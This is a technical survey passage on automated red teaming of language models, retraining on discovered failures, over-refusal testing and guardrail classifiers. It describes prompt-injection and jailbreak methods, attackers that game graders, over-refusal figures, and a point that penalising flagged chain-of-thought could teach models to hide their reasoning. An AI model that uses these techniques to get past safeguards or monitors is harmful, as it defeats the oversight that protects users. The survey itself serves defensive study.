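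Two filters stop GPT-Red from earning rewards for worthless attacks. One rejects any attack that already contains the forbidden content and only asks for it in another form, such as a translation, because the reply would score highly without telling the user anything new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Participants in Anthropic's bounty had exploited rubrics in a similar way.

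Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks that use images. They claim little about its jailbreaks except that some succeed against every model it trained on. Its results on prompt injection are therefore weak evidence of how well it would find gaps in a model's refusals, for example of dangerous chemistry questions.

### Google's automated red teaming of Gemini

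Google's system for attacking Gemini also began with prompt injection. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a framework with more than one automated attacker. Google assumes that one of them can read only the target's text, not its probabilities, which puts it closer to an outsider's position than GPT-Red was in training. Running the same attackers against each new version lets Google track whether its defences are improving, though it doesn't expect any single defence to solve the problem.

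The trade publication SecurityWeek reports that when Google's attackers adapted to the defences of Gemini 2.0, their attacks succeeded more often in 16 of 24 cases. In those cases, a test with fixed attacks would have made the defence look stronger than it was. The count doesn't show how large the increases were. For Gemini 2.5, Google attacked the model continuously and trained it on some of the successful attacks.

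In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) needed disguised requests for help with cyberattacks to test whether classifiers would still recognise them. They first built a querying attacker, which wrote a jailbreak, received feedback on whether it had worked, and tried again. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request once, with no feedback. The querying attacker did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, so they used the single rewrites.

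The rewrites were still effective. When instructed to pick out harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the plain ones and 20.7% of the rewritten ones.

OpenAI found that querying makes an attacker more successful. The results may differ because the two teams attacked different models for different purposes, and OpenAI's attacker received much more information after each attempt. Further attempts also add less when a single rewrite often succeeds, so the elaborate attacker might have been worthwhile against a stronger defence. A developer should still try a simple attacker before building an elaborate one, since Kramár and colleagues learned that theirs was not worthwhile only by comparing the two. They also report early success in improving their automated red teaming with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves computer programs by repeatedly changing and testing them.

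Google tested Gemini 4 Argon with both people and automated attackers. According to thezvi, the model's safety report says it resisted prompt injections "in most test scenarios" and did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests. The Italian news site Punto Informatico, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that the model followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases. That rate is low, but the article doesn't say how strong the attackers were, how many tries they had, or whether the rate is per attempt or per goal. An attack that works once in 150 tries is a serious problem if the attacker can send a thousand emails. Google assesses jailbreak resistance separately for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, which is sensible because a model can be well defended in one area and weak in another.

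### How attacker models fail

An attacker model can end up repeating one trick. For example, Perez and colleagues' trained attacker put the same word in most of its questions. Unless the developer also rewards variety, training does not push an attacker that has found a successful trick to try others. The developer may then train the chat model against that trick, see the success rate per attempt fall, and conclude that the model is safer in general.

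OpenAI's use of many defenders is one way to prevent this. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red produces varied attacks even when it repeats the same task, and that a few examples or general guidance can steer it towards other strategies. They base the claim about variety on reading its attacks. Counting its distinct strategies would provide stronger evidence.

Attackers also learn to cheat the grader. Suppose a model must never state a price, and the program that checks its answers flags any number. An attacker that gets the model to mention a date would earn the reward even though the model obeyed its rule. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities in a rule's wording or in the program that checks it. These false successes make the attack statistics wrong, and if the developer trains on them, the model could also learn to avoid dates. OpenAI's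 validity check and its filters for jailbreaks remove some of this cheating, but each covers only the kinds that someone has thought of.

Wan and colleagues' comparison of evaluators showed that graders also mislabel harm when no attacker is trying to fool them. Automated rewriting can cause further errors, because a harmful request can become harmless when a model disguises it. Kramár and colleagues therefore had a language model check whether the target's answer to each rewritten request was harmful. When OpenAI tried the human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a person inspected it and found that the grader was wrong.

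These errors matter more as the model under attack gets better at resisting. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and the grader wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes. If 2,000 attempts really succeed, the 80 false alarms hardly affect the result. If only 20 succeed, there are about 100 false alarms, and most of the recorded successes are mistakes. A person can read those 120 answers and throw out the false alarms, but finding the harmful answers that the grader missed is much harder, because they are among nearly 10,000 recorded failures. A trained attacker also gets no reward for the missed answers, so it will tend to stop using the attacks that produced them.

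## Turning failures into new training data

Developers check that a recorded failure is real before they use it, because training on a harmless answer mislabeled as a failure would teach the model to avoid that answer. They also build many related examples, because a single conversation would teach the model little beyond that conversation.

### From log entry to training example

The developer in the earlier example has a log of its model writing a fraudulent bank message as part of a story. It must first confirm that the answer broke the content policy. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built a system that automates this step and the ones after it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scores each answer from 1, for a clear refusal, to 5, for an answer that does everything the request asked. Only attacks whose answers score 5 go into the training data. This keeps out many false successes,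 but it also excludes answers that score 4, which contain explicitly forbidden content according to the judge's instructions. A convincing but unfinished bank message might score 4 and be left out of the training data.

The system then deletes duplicates and any prompt reserved for testing. It removes only exact copies, so a reworded test prompt can stay in the training data and inflate later test results.

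Next, the developer looks for failures with the same cause. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this in *STEPSAFE* for a model that monitors AI agents. After each round of training, they sort the monitor's errors by the rule the agent broke, the mistake it made, the harm that resulted and the source of the pressure on the agent. Language models that specialise in areas such as security or office operations then write new cases for the categories with many errors or few examples, and a reviewer model checks them. For the bank message, this sorting could show whether the problem comes from fiction, impersonating companies or long conversations, each of which would need different variants.

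Gu and colleagues pair every unsafe case with a harmless twin that has the same goal and opening but differs in one detail, such as who receives a file. A twin for the bank story could keep the characters and plot but ask for the scene in which the bank's fraud officer explains how she recognised the message as false. Since nearly everything else is the same, the model has to learn from the detail that makes one case unsafe and the other harmless.

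Each prompt also needs a good answer. A person or a stronger model can write it, or the model in training can produce several answers for a grader to choose from. Finally, the developer mixes the new examples with ordinary ones so that the model doesn't lose other skills. When Zheng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, the first round used 8,400 examples. About 65% were harmful requests, 15% were harmless ones and 20% were general instructions unrelated to safety. By the third round, 28% were harmful and 52% were harmless. The team took a fifth of the third-round set from earlier rounds' safety examples so that the model would keep its existing defences.

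### Imitation, preference pairs and graded rewards

Developers have three main ways to train on these examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a good answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The training algorithm minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *y_t* is the word at position *t* in the answer, *y_{<t}* stands for the words before it, and *π_θ* is the probability that the model, with weights *θ*, gives to that word. Suppose a three-word answer has word probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The model would write the whole answer with probability 0.1, and the loss is 2.30. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The model sees what a good answer looks like, but the loss contains nothing about the fraudulent message it should stop writing.

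Preference pairs include both. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on chosen and rejected answers without first training a separate reward model of the kind Meta used for Llama 2. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

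Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen answer and *y_r* the rejected one. *π_θ* is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and *π_ref* is the probability that a copy frozen before training gives to it. As in the reward model's loss, *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger value of the constant *β* keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

At the start the two copies are identical, both fractions equal 1, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and training makes the safe version of the bank story ten times as likely and the fraudulent one a hundred times less likely. The expression in square brackets is then 6.9, and the loss falls to 0.41. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it would also be 0.41 if the safe story became ten times *less* likely and the fraudulent one ten thousand times less likely. The model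 would then be writing something else, perhaps a refusal. This is one reason to combine DPO with supervised examples and to read the model's answers after training.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader gives each one a reward. A common method compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k$$

where *G* is the number of answers, *r_i* is the reward for answer *i*, and *A_i* is its advantage. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Say the model answers the bank prompt four times. One answer continues the story safely and earns 1, two are flat refusals and earn 0.4 each, and one contains a usable message and earns 0. The average is 0.45, so the advantages are 0.55, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.45.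 The refusals become slightly less likely because the model has shown that it can do better.

If all four answers were refusals, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. So before this stage, Zheng and colleagues have the model answer each candidate prompt eight times, and they keep only the prompts that get both passing and failing answers.

Wallace and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning needs complete model answers, while reinforcement learning can start from the malicious prompts alone and reinforce whatever safe behaviour the model produces. It isn't clear which stage contributes more to safety. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its main training combined with supervised fine-tuning,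 not from reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise. The team does not extend the finding to other companies' models and warns that it may not hold for later versions of Gemini.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) is one of the fuller public accounts of repeated safety training. Phi-3 was a family of three small models, the smallest of which could run on a phone. One group at Microsoft collected data and trained the models for safety, and another, the company's central AI red team, attacked them independently.

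The training group began with public safety datasets, which it improved partly by having GPT-4 write new answers. It combined these with ordinary preference data and used the mix for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It trained several candidates on different combinations of data, benchmarked them, and sent the best to the red team. The red team's findings led to new datasets aimed at specific failures. The training group used each dataset for fine-tuning or for preference pairs, depending on which worked better, and then repeated the cycle.

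The red team imitated two kinds of user. An unskilled one simply asked for harmful content, in a single message or over five or eight turns, with GPT-4 playing the user in the longer conversations. A somewhat more capable one used simple encodings and jailbreaks that were already public, or built up to a harmful request gradually. Software generated many of the attacks and scored the answers, and people checked and corrected the scores. All the testing of the original Phi-3 models was in English.

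After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful answers on average than versions without the safety training when tested on a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft does not give the number of rounds or the results of each, so the improvement may have come mostly from the first. The red team's findings had also shaped the training data, so the figure shows that Microsoft fixed many of the problems it had found, but it is weaker evidence about problems nobody had found.

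A separate benchmark, in which a model simulated hostile conversations, showed a smaller difference. In its jailbreak scenario, the three Phi-3 models produced at least mildly harmful content in 10.7% to 12.3% of cases, compared with 15% for the older and smaller Phi-2. Phi-3.5's refusals held up well in the multilingual tests, except that role play over several turns led it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English.

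### GPT-5.6: weak attacks for training, strong ones for testing

OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's training to answer the objection that a developer's tests resemble its training data. Wallace and colleagues ran each of GPT-Red's prompt injections several times against a defender model and ranked the injections by how often they succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and excluded all of agentic coding, in which the model works with files and software tools, from this training.

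GPT-5.6 resisted just over half of these held-out attacks in the weakest group and 89% in the best, so at least some of what it learned carried over to harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks. Some of the failures in the weakest group may be errors in the tests themselves, since Wallace and colleagues say that faulty labels and ambiguous tasks sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

For another test, GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection competition. It could query each model and revise its attacks. Its success rate per attempt fell with every new model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI left out the safeguards outside the model that a real attacker would also face. However, a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. The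 true figure is probably lower, because an attacker who fails once in a scenario is likely to fail there again.

The biggest gain was on attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning so that it treats an outsider's text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-Red discovered this class of attack, so the result shows how well training can close a gap once a developer has found it.

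GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and ran the competition test, so GPT-5.6 may have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red. The best evidence against this is that GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks saved from the competition. But people wrote those attacks without access to GPT-5.6, and someone who could study it might do better. Successive models also differed in much besides their safety training, so the fall in attack success rates between versions doesn't measure the effect of GPT-Red's attacks alone.

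### What Google trains Gemini 4 on, and what it leaves out

Google publishes less about how it turns failures into training examples. According to thezvi, the model training section of the Gemini 4 Argon safety report lists filtering of the training data, monitoring during the main training, selection of post-training data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also describes a system that tracks how easily users can steer the model towards different viewpoints and values. Punto Informatico adds that Google trained the model to respect the limits of the systems it works in, to report bad results honestly, and to stop and ask a person for confirmation. This training is mostly relevant to agents, which can fail through their actions as well as their answers.

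The safety report is more specific about failures that Google does not train on. Google runs monitors that read the model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and it uses their findings to fix weaknesses in its systems but avoids using them as a training signal. If training penalised the model whenever its written reasoning triggered a monitor, the model could learn to write more innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. The developer would then get fewer alerts and lose a way of finding problems.

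This policy has a drawback, because a monitor may be the only safeguard that catches a particular failure. The developer can still look for the cause and write new tests or training tasks by hand, but this takes longer than training directly on the flagged cases.

### ReSI: automating the rounds

Zheng and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, automated most of the break-fix cycle. At the start of each round, three automated attack methods search for failures in the current model. The system then runs a short training trial for each combination of attack method and training method, usually with 512 successful attacks. It runs full training with the two best combinations, and GPT-4o chooses adjustments if the results are poor.

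An updated model replaces the current one only if attacks succeed less often than before on a fixed set of held-out requests. It must also score no more than three percentage points below the original model at answering harmless questions and at following instructions. If it refuses too many harmless questions, the system adds harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data. If it follows instructions less well, the system adds more general examples or trains more gently. The loop ends when no new version passes, or after a set number of rounds.

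The table shows results for four open models. The WildJailbreak dataset supplied the training requests and separate requests for the test. X-Teaming, an attack method not used in training, uses several language models to plan and adapt a conversation over multiple turns. Both attack success rates are per goal.

| Model | WildJailbreak success, before and after | X-Teaming success, before and after | Harmless questions refused, before and after |
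|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.05%, 0.45% | 80.50%, 16.98% | 4.0%, 1.2% |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 85.15%, 2.60% | 100%, 27.67% | 4.0%, 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.15%, 0.70% | 98.74%, 37.74% | 3.6%, 1.6% |
| Safin-1 | 2.10%, 0.35% | 64.78%, 43.40% | 11.6%, 14.4% |

The X-Teaming results matter most because the method was not used in training or in choosing between versions. Its average success rate fell from 86% to 31%. Among four leading models from other developers, including Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate was 57%, for GPT-5.6 Luna. However, GPT-4o judged both the training attacks and the final tests, so the models may have learned partly to satisfy that judge. Also, only answers that GPT-4o scored 5 counted as successful attacks, so the table counts an answer that contained forbidden content, but not everything the user wanted, as a successful defence.

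### Over-refusal and safe completions

Training on attack data can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks. For example, if nearly all the training prompts that ask for a story involving a bank should be refused, the model can achieve a low training loss by refusing every such prompt, without learning a more precise rule. Ordinary training data seldom corrects this, because few ordinary users ask for stories about banks.

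Developers test whether a model refuses safe requests by asking it harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a widely used set, has 250 of these questions and 200 harmful requests for comparison. Microsoft ran it on Phi-3 and several other small models in 2024.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
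| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

In these figures, the models that refused more harmful requests often refused more harmless ones too, and *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* treats this as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. But Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful requests than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many harmless ones. The trade-off therefore depends on how the developer trains the model, and making a model safer doesn't have to mean a high rate of over-refusal.

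The 2026 results support this. Zheng and colleagues tested two other automated training methods alongside their own. One, MAGIC, trains an attacker and a defender against each other. On Ministral, it cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 85% to 9%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 4% to 16.4%. ReSI cut attack success further, to 2.6%, with 6.8% of harmless questions refused. ReSI's reward may partly explain the difference. In its reinforcement-learning stage, a response to a harmful request is rewarded if it is safe, but a response to a harmless one must be safe and also comply in full, so even a partial refusal gets no reward.

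XSTest can detect only fairly large changes. Each question is worth 0.4 percentage points, so Ministral's rise from 4% to 6.8% amounts to seven questions in a single run. The graders in ReSI's test checked only whether the model complied, so a wrong answer counted as a good one. The system had also used some of the same questions in its gate, which makes its results on them look better than they would on new questions. Wallace and colleagues say they tracked over-refusal in GPT-5.6 too, but they give no figure for it in their main results.

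Another weakness of refusal training is that it often forces the model to choose between full help and none. OpenAI introduced safe completions in 2025 to address this by evaluating the model's answer during training instead of the user's request. The model should help as much as it can within the content policy. Someone who asks about cleaning products that produce a dangerous gas could get a list of products to keep apart, the symptoms of exposure and advice on ventilation, but no instructions for making the gas. That answer is acceptable whether or not the person is a worried parent, so the model doesn't have to infer who is asking.

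The approach also makes mistakes less harmful. If a model trained only to refuse or comply misjudges a request, it fully helps someone it should have refused, while a model that withholds the dangerous details reveals less. But a user may be able to combine partial answers from several conversations, which a grader who scores each conversation separately would miss.

The harm score in GPT-Red's jailbreak tasks doesn't reward usefulness, so other training tasks have to teach the defender to prefer a safe completion to a refusal. Counting only refusals can't show whether the defender balances usefulness and safety well. Graders would have to judge both how useful and how harmful each partial answer was.

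### Whether repeated rounds converge

ReSI's loops stopped well before the models ran out of failures, although the number should shrink towards zero if each round removes some and adds none. The loops ended after one accepted round for Safin, two each for Qwen and Ministral, and three for DeepSeek. Zheng and colleagues report that in every case no further update passed the gate, yet X-Teaming still succeeded on 17% to 43% of its goals.

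The gate may partly explain the stopping. When a model already resists over 95% of WildJailbreak attacks, the system by default measures improvement on 50 requests that use H-CoT, an attack that targets the model's reasoning about safety. DeepSeek's final version resisted all 50, so no later version could have scored higher, even though X-Teaming was still succeeding on more than a third of its goals.

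Overfitting to known attacks is clearest in the methods ReSI was compared with. A3, which trains a model on pairs of harmful and harmless requests, reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Ministral from 85% to 20%. On the same model, the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack new to the model, fell only from 100% to 96%.

Resistance to one kind of attack is also weak evidence of resistance to another. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) credits safety training with greatly improving the model's resistance to attack, and reports that user jailbreaks obtained forbidden answers in only 1% to 2% of cases. But the model broke the rules in 30% of cases on a test of harmful agent tasks, and 33% of prompt injections succeeded on another test.

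More training can undo progress. In one round with Qwen, a short trial lowered the success rate of H-CoT attacks to 16%. A full run with four times as many examples lowered it only to 26%, and that model failed the gate because it followed instructions less well than the original. Reinforcement learning then cut the rate to 4% after 20 steps, but it was back up to 8% by step 50. These tests are small, and each H-CoT request counts for two percentage points, but the results are a good reason to test several versions from a training run rather than assume the last is best.

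Safety training can damage skills that the developer's checks do not cover. Ministral passed the gate on harmless questions and instructions, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 66% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 73% to 70% on a broader test of knowledge. The gate did not test either skill. The other three models held steady or improved on the science questions, so safety training does not inevitably cause this loss.

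There is less evidence about whether fixed failures return. In Meta's retests of Llama 2, about one in ten earlier attacks still worked on the next version, but those attacks had never been fixed. ReSI's default settings would allow some fixed failures to return. Once the system is measuring improvement on H-CoT, an update can pass even if WildJailbreak attacks succeed up to two percentage points more often than on the previous version. Because the baseline moves with each version, small losses could build up over several rounds. The system avoids this problem for over-refusal and instruction following by always comparing those scores with the original model. A developer could avoid it for old attacks by keeping every confirmed failure and comparing each new version with the best earlier result.

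## How a guardrail classifier is built

After several rounds of retraining, the models that Zheng and colleagues tested were still vulnerable to an attack method not used in their training. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar limit when they tried to train away harmful behaviour using attacks that had succeeded. The improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code, so they tried guardrail classifiers, which only have to recognise forbidden content and do not have to answer the user.

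### Before, after or during the answer

A classifier that reads the prompt can block a request before the chat model writes anything. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that blocking early saves the cost of generating an answer. The classifier can also run while the chat model starts work, so the user may not notice a delay. But the classifier has to judge the request without seeing the model's response. A harmless request to an image generator can produce an indecent picture, and a request for a crime story may produce a fraudulent message that someone could send.

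A classifier that checks the finished answer can judge the whole text, including a message inside a story. However, the developer must hold the answer back until the check is complete, so the user has to wait. A classifier that reads only the answer also lacks the context of the prompt. If the user set up a code there, an answer in that code may look like nonsense or like a conversation about something else. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their prompt classifier to block attempts to set up such codes, whatever the subject. Anthropic's 2026 system instead uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together.

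A classifier can also score the answer while the chat model is writing it. This lets the user read along, as most people expect from a chat product, but the classifier has to score unfinished text. A paragraph about chlorine may begin advice on swimming pools or instructions for a weapon. If the classifier waits for more text, the user may already have read the dangerous part.

### What the user sees after a block

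When a classifier blocks a prompt or a finished answer, the application has nothing to show unless its developer has planned for this. Google notes in its developer guidance that most popular chatbots show a fixed message saying they can't help with the request. This looks to the user much like a refusal by the chat model.

A block during the answer is more noticeable because the text stops partway through. In Anthropic's design, the system can't remove text the user has already received, and it can't resume the answer if the next sentence would have shown that the answer was harmless.

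A developer could also send a blocked request to a different model, such as one that knows less about the dangerous subject. A student with an innocent chemistry question would still get an answer, so a false alarm would do less harm. But some forbidden requests would also reach the second model, which would have to be good enough at refusing them.

### Written rules for two kinds of content

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. After running a bug bounty on a strict prototype, Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It used one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

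Building the classifier started with a constitution, a list of rules in plain language. Its rules on forbidden content cover acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled group. They also cover getting around the controls on chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2.

The allowed side is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as baking, soap making and school experiments, and everyday subjects such as gardening. It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as planning a phishing scam. The classifiers should let these harmful requests through because they are meant to stop only chemical weapons, and the chat model's own training has to handle the rest.

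The allowed rules also help the classifiers catch attacks. In one experiment, adding examples generated from these rules improved jailbreak detection by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained a fixed set of harmless conversations. A classifier that has seen few examples of harmless chemistry is likely to give it high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students and cooks, and more harmful requests get through.

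### From rules to training examples

Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model write requests for every category in the constitution, then write both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model removed any refusals. A refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

The team then used language models to vary the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them into other languages, changing the instructions that came before the conversation, and rewriting requests in the style of known jailbreaks. The team also combined these changes, so one request might appear in French, inside a role play, with different vocabulary. Each variant kept the original example's label because the meaning had not changed. Detection generally improved as the team used more kinds of variation,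 and it also improved with more training data and larger classifiers.

This method lets a developer respond to a new threat by adding a rule and generating thousands of examples, without waiting for real users to ask forbidden questions. But the quality of the examples depends on the models that write them. For the bounty prototype, the team had also used attacks written by an automated red-teaming system. The team left these out of the chemical-weapons version because the system's supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable. For ordinary harmless requests, the team used text collected from contractors rather than users' conversations.

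The team trained both classifiers from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that had not been post-trained. Classifiers built from the finished chat model did worse, probably because that model had already been trained to treat certain topics as harmful. For example, it might treat every discussion of explosives as forbidden, although the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

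### Scoring the answer token by token

The prompt classifier works like an ordinary language model. It receives the conversation with a description of the task and completes a sentence stating whether the conversation was harmful.

The answer classifier has an extra layer that gives a score between 0 and 1 after every token (a word or part of a word). The score estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful. Training minimises

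$$L = \lambda L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, *p_t* is the score after token *t*, and *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The term BCE, for binary cross-entropy, equals −log *p_t* for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p_t*) for a harmless one. *L*_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token, with a weight *λ*, and helps to keep the classifier from overfitting to the labels.

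Every token in an answer has the same label, even if the first few sentences are innocent. Suppose 100 training answers begin by telling the reader to put on gloves, and two of them go on to give forbidden instructions. The loss on that opening is lowest if the classifier gives it a score of 0.02. The score should rise only when the text begins to differ from the 98 harmless answers.

In use, a single high score ends the answer, whatever the later scores would have been. Sharma and colleagues build this into the training by gradually replacing the score at each token, *s_t*, with the highest score so far:

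$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{k \leq t} s_k$$

The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Suppose a harmless answer has scores of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.20 after its three tokens. At the start of training, the loss at the last token is −log 0.80, or 0.22. Once *ω* reaches 1, the loss there is based on the highest score, 0.60, and rises to −log 0.40, or 0.92. The classifier therefore learns to avoid brief false alarms. The team did not use the highest score from the start because the training signal would then have come from only one token, which can make training unstable.

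Completing a sentence was the more accurate method for both prompts and answers. The team still chose the extra layer for answers because it made it simpler to score text as the model wrote it. They accepted some loss of accuracy so that answers could appear without delay.

### Jailbreaks, refusals and cost

To test the chemical-weapons classifiers, the team generated jailbreaks for ten forbidden questions by combining published attacks, attacks from its own red teaming, and changes such as translation. It removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. 5,681 attempts used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, including some designed to defeat classifiers.

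An attempt counted as a success only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only answer, including at least two harmful ones, and a language model confirmed that the answer addressed the original question. By this measure, Anthropic reports that 86% of attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

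The 86% comes from a test set from which the team had removed weak attacks. On a random sample of prompts from the first bounty, the same kind of chat model without classifiers gave a harmful answer only 14% of the time. A helpful-only model did so just 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards. Adding the prototype's prompt classifier reduced the rate to 2%. Adding its answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, stopping three-quarters of the remaining attacks.

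Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the answer classifier stopped the text in time. Of 10,000 attempts, the chemical-weapons system failed to block 3.3% and blocked another 1.17% only after the user would have received harmful information. Checking only whether the classifier eventually flagged each answer would have missed these late blocks.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant, but this is partly because the sample was small. Broader rules led to more false alarms. When the team applied its improved method to the constitution covering all CBRN weapons, the false positive rate on the same service was about 1.74%.

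Chemists would notice the classifiers much more than other users. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations, the chat model refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally wrongly flagged fewer questions while catching the same share of attacks, so the problem seems to come partly from the small model's limited ability in chemistry.

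The team estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computing an answer, based on Anthropic's model prices and 1,000 real exchanges. The average prompt in these exchanges had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. Prompts therefore made up about 97% of the text the classifiers processed, and a service with shorter prompts and longer answers would have a different overhead. The team also assumed that the developer stores and reuses parts of the classifiers' computation.

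Fixed test prompts can't adapt to the defence, so in February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people then did. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close. Participants had an automated grader that showed when an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. But an attacker needs only one successful strategy, and the 4.4% from the automated test gave little indication of how long people would take to find one.

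### gpt-oss-safeguard: a policy supplied with each case

Constitutional Classifiers learn their rules from examples, so changing the rules requires new examples and more training. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a different kind of classifier (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The developer gives the model a written policy and the text to judge, which can be a user's message, an answer or a whole conversation. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a label. Anyone can download the model, which has a version with about 120 billion parameters (weights) and one with about 20 billion.

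For example, a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, and could quickly change the definition of cheating. OpenAI based the model on the approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it had trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the judgments of human experts.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't allowed, and four to six short examples close to the boundary. Early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. The guide advises against words such as "generally" because they make it unclear when a rule applies. Writing good policies still takes work, and in March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for products used by teenagers (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences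 for teens*, 2026).

The figures below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first test, each model received several policies at once and got credit for a case only if it applied all of them correctly.

| Model | Correct on all policies | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
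| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A model can score 46.3% and still get most individual judgments right. With five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right in about 47% of cases. The score is still a concern for developers who want one call to cover many kinds of harm. OpenAI has found that each additional policy reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

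OpenAI names two main limits of the model. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate, especially for complex risks. The model also takes more time and computing power than a conventional classifier, so OpenAI advises developers to use smaller classifiers to select which content it checks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power.

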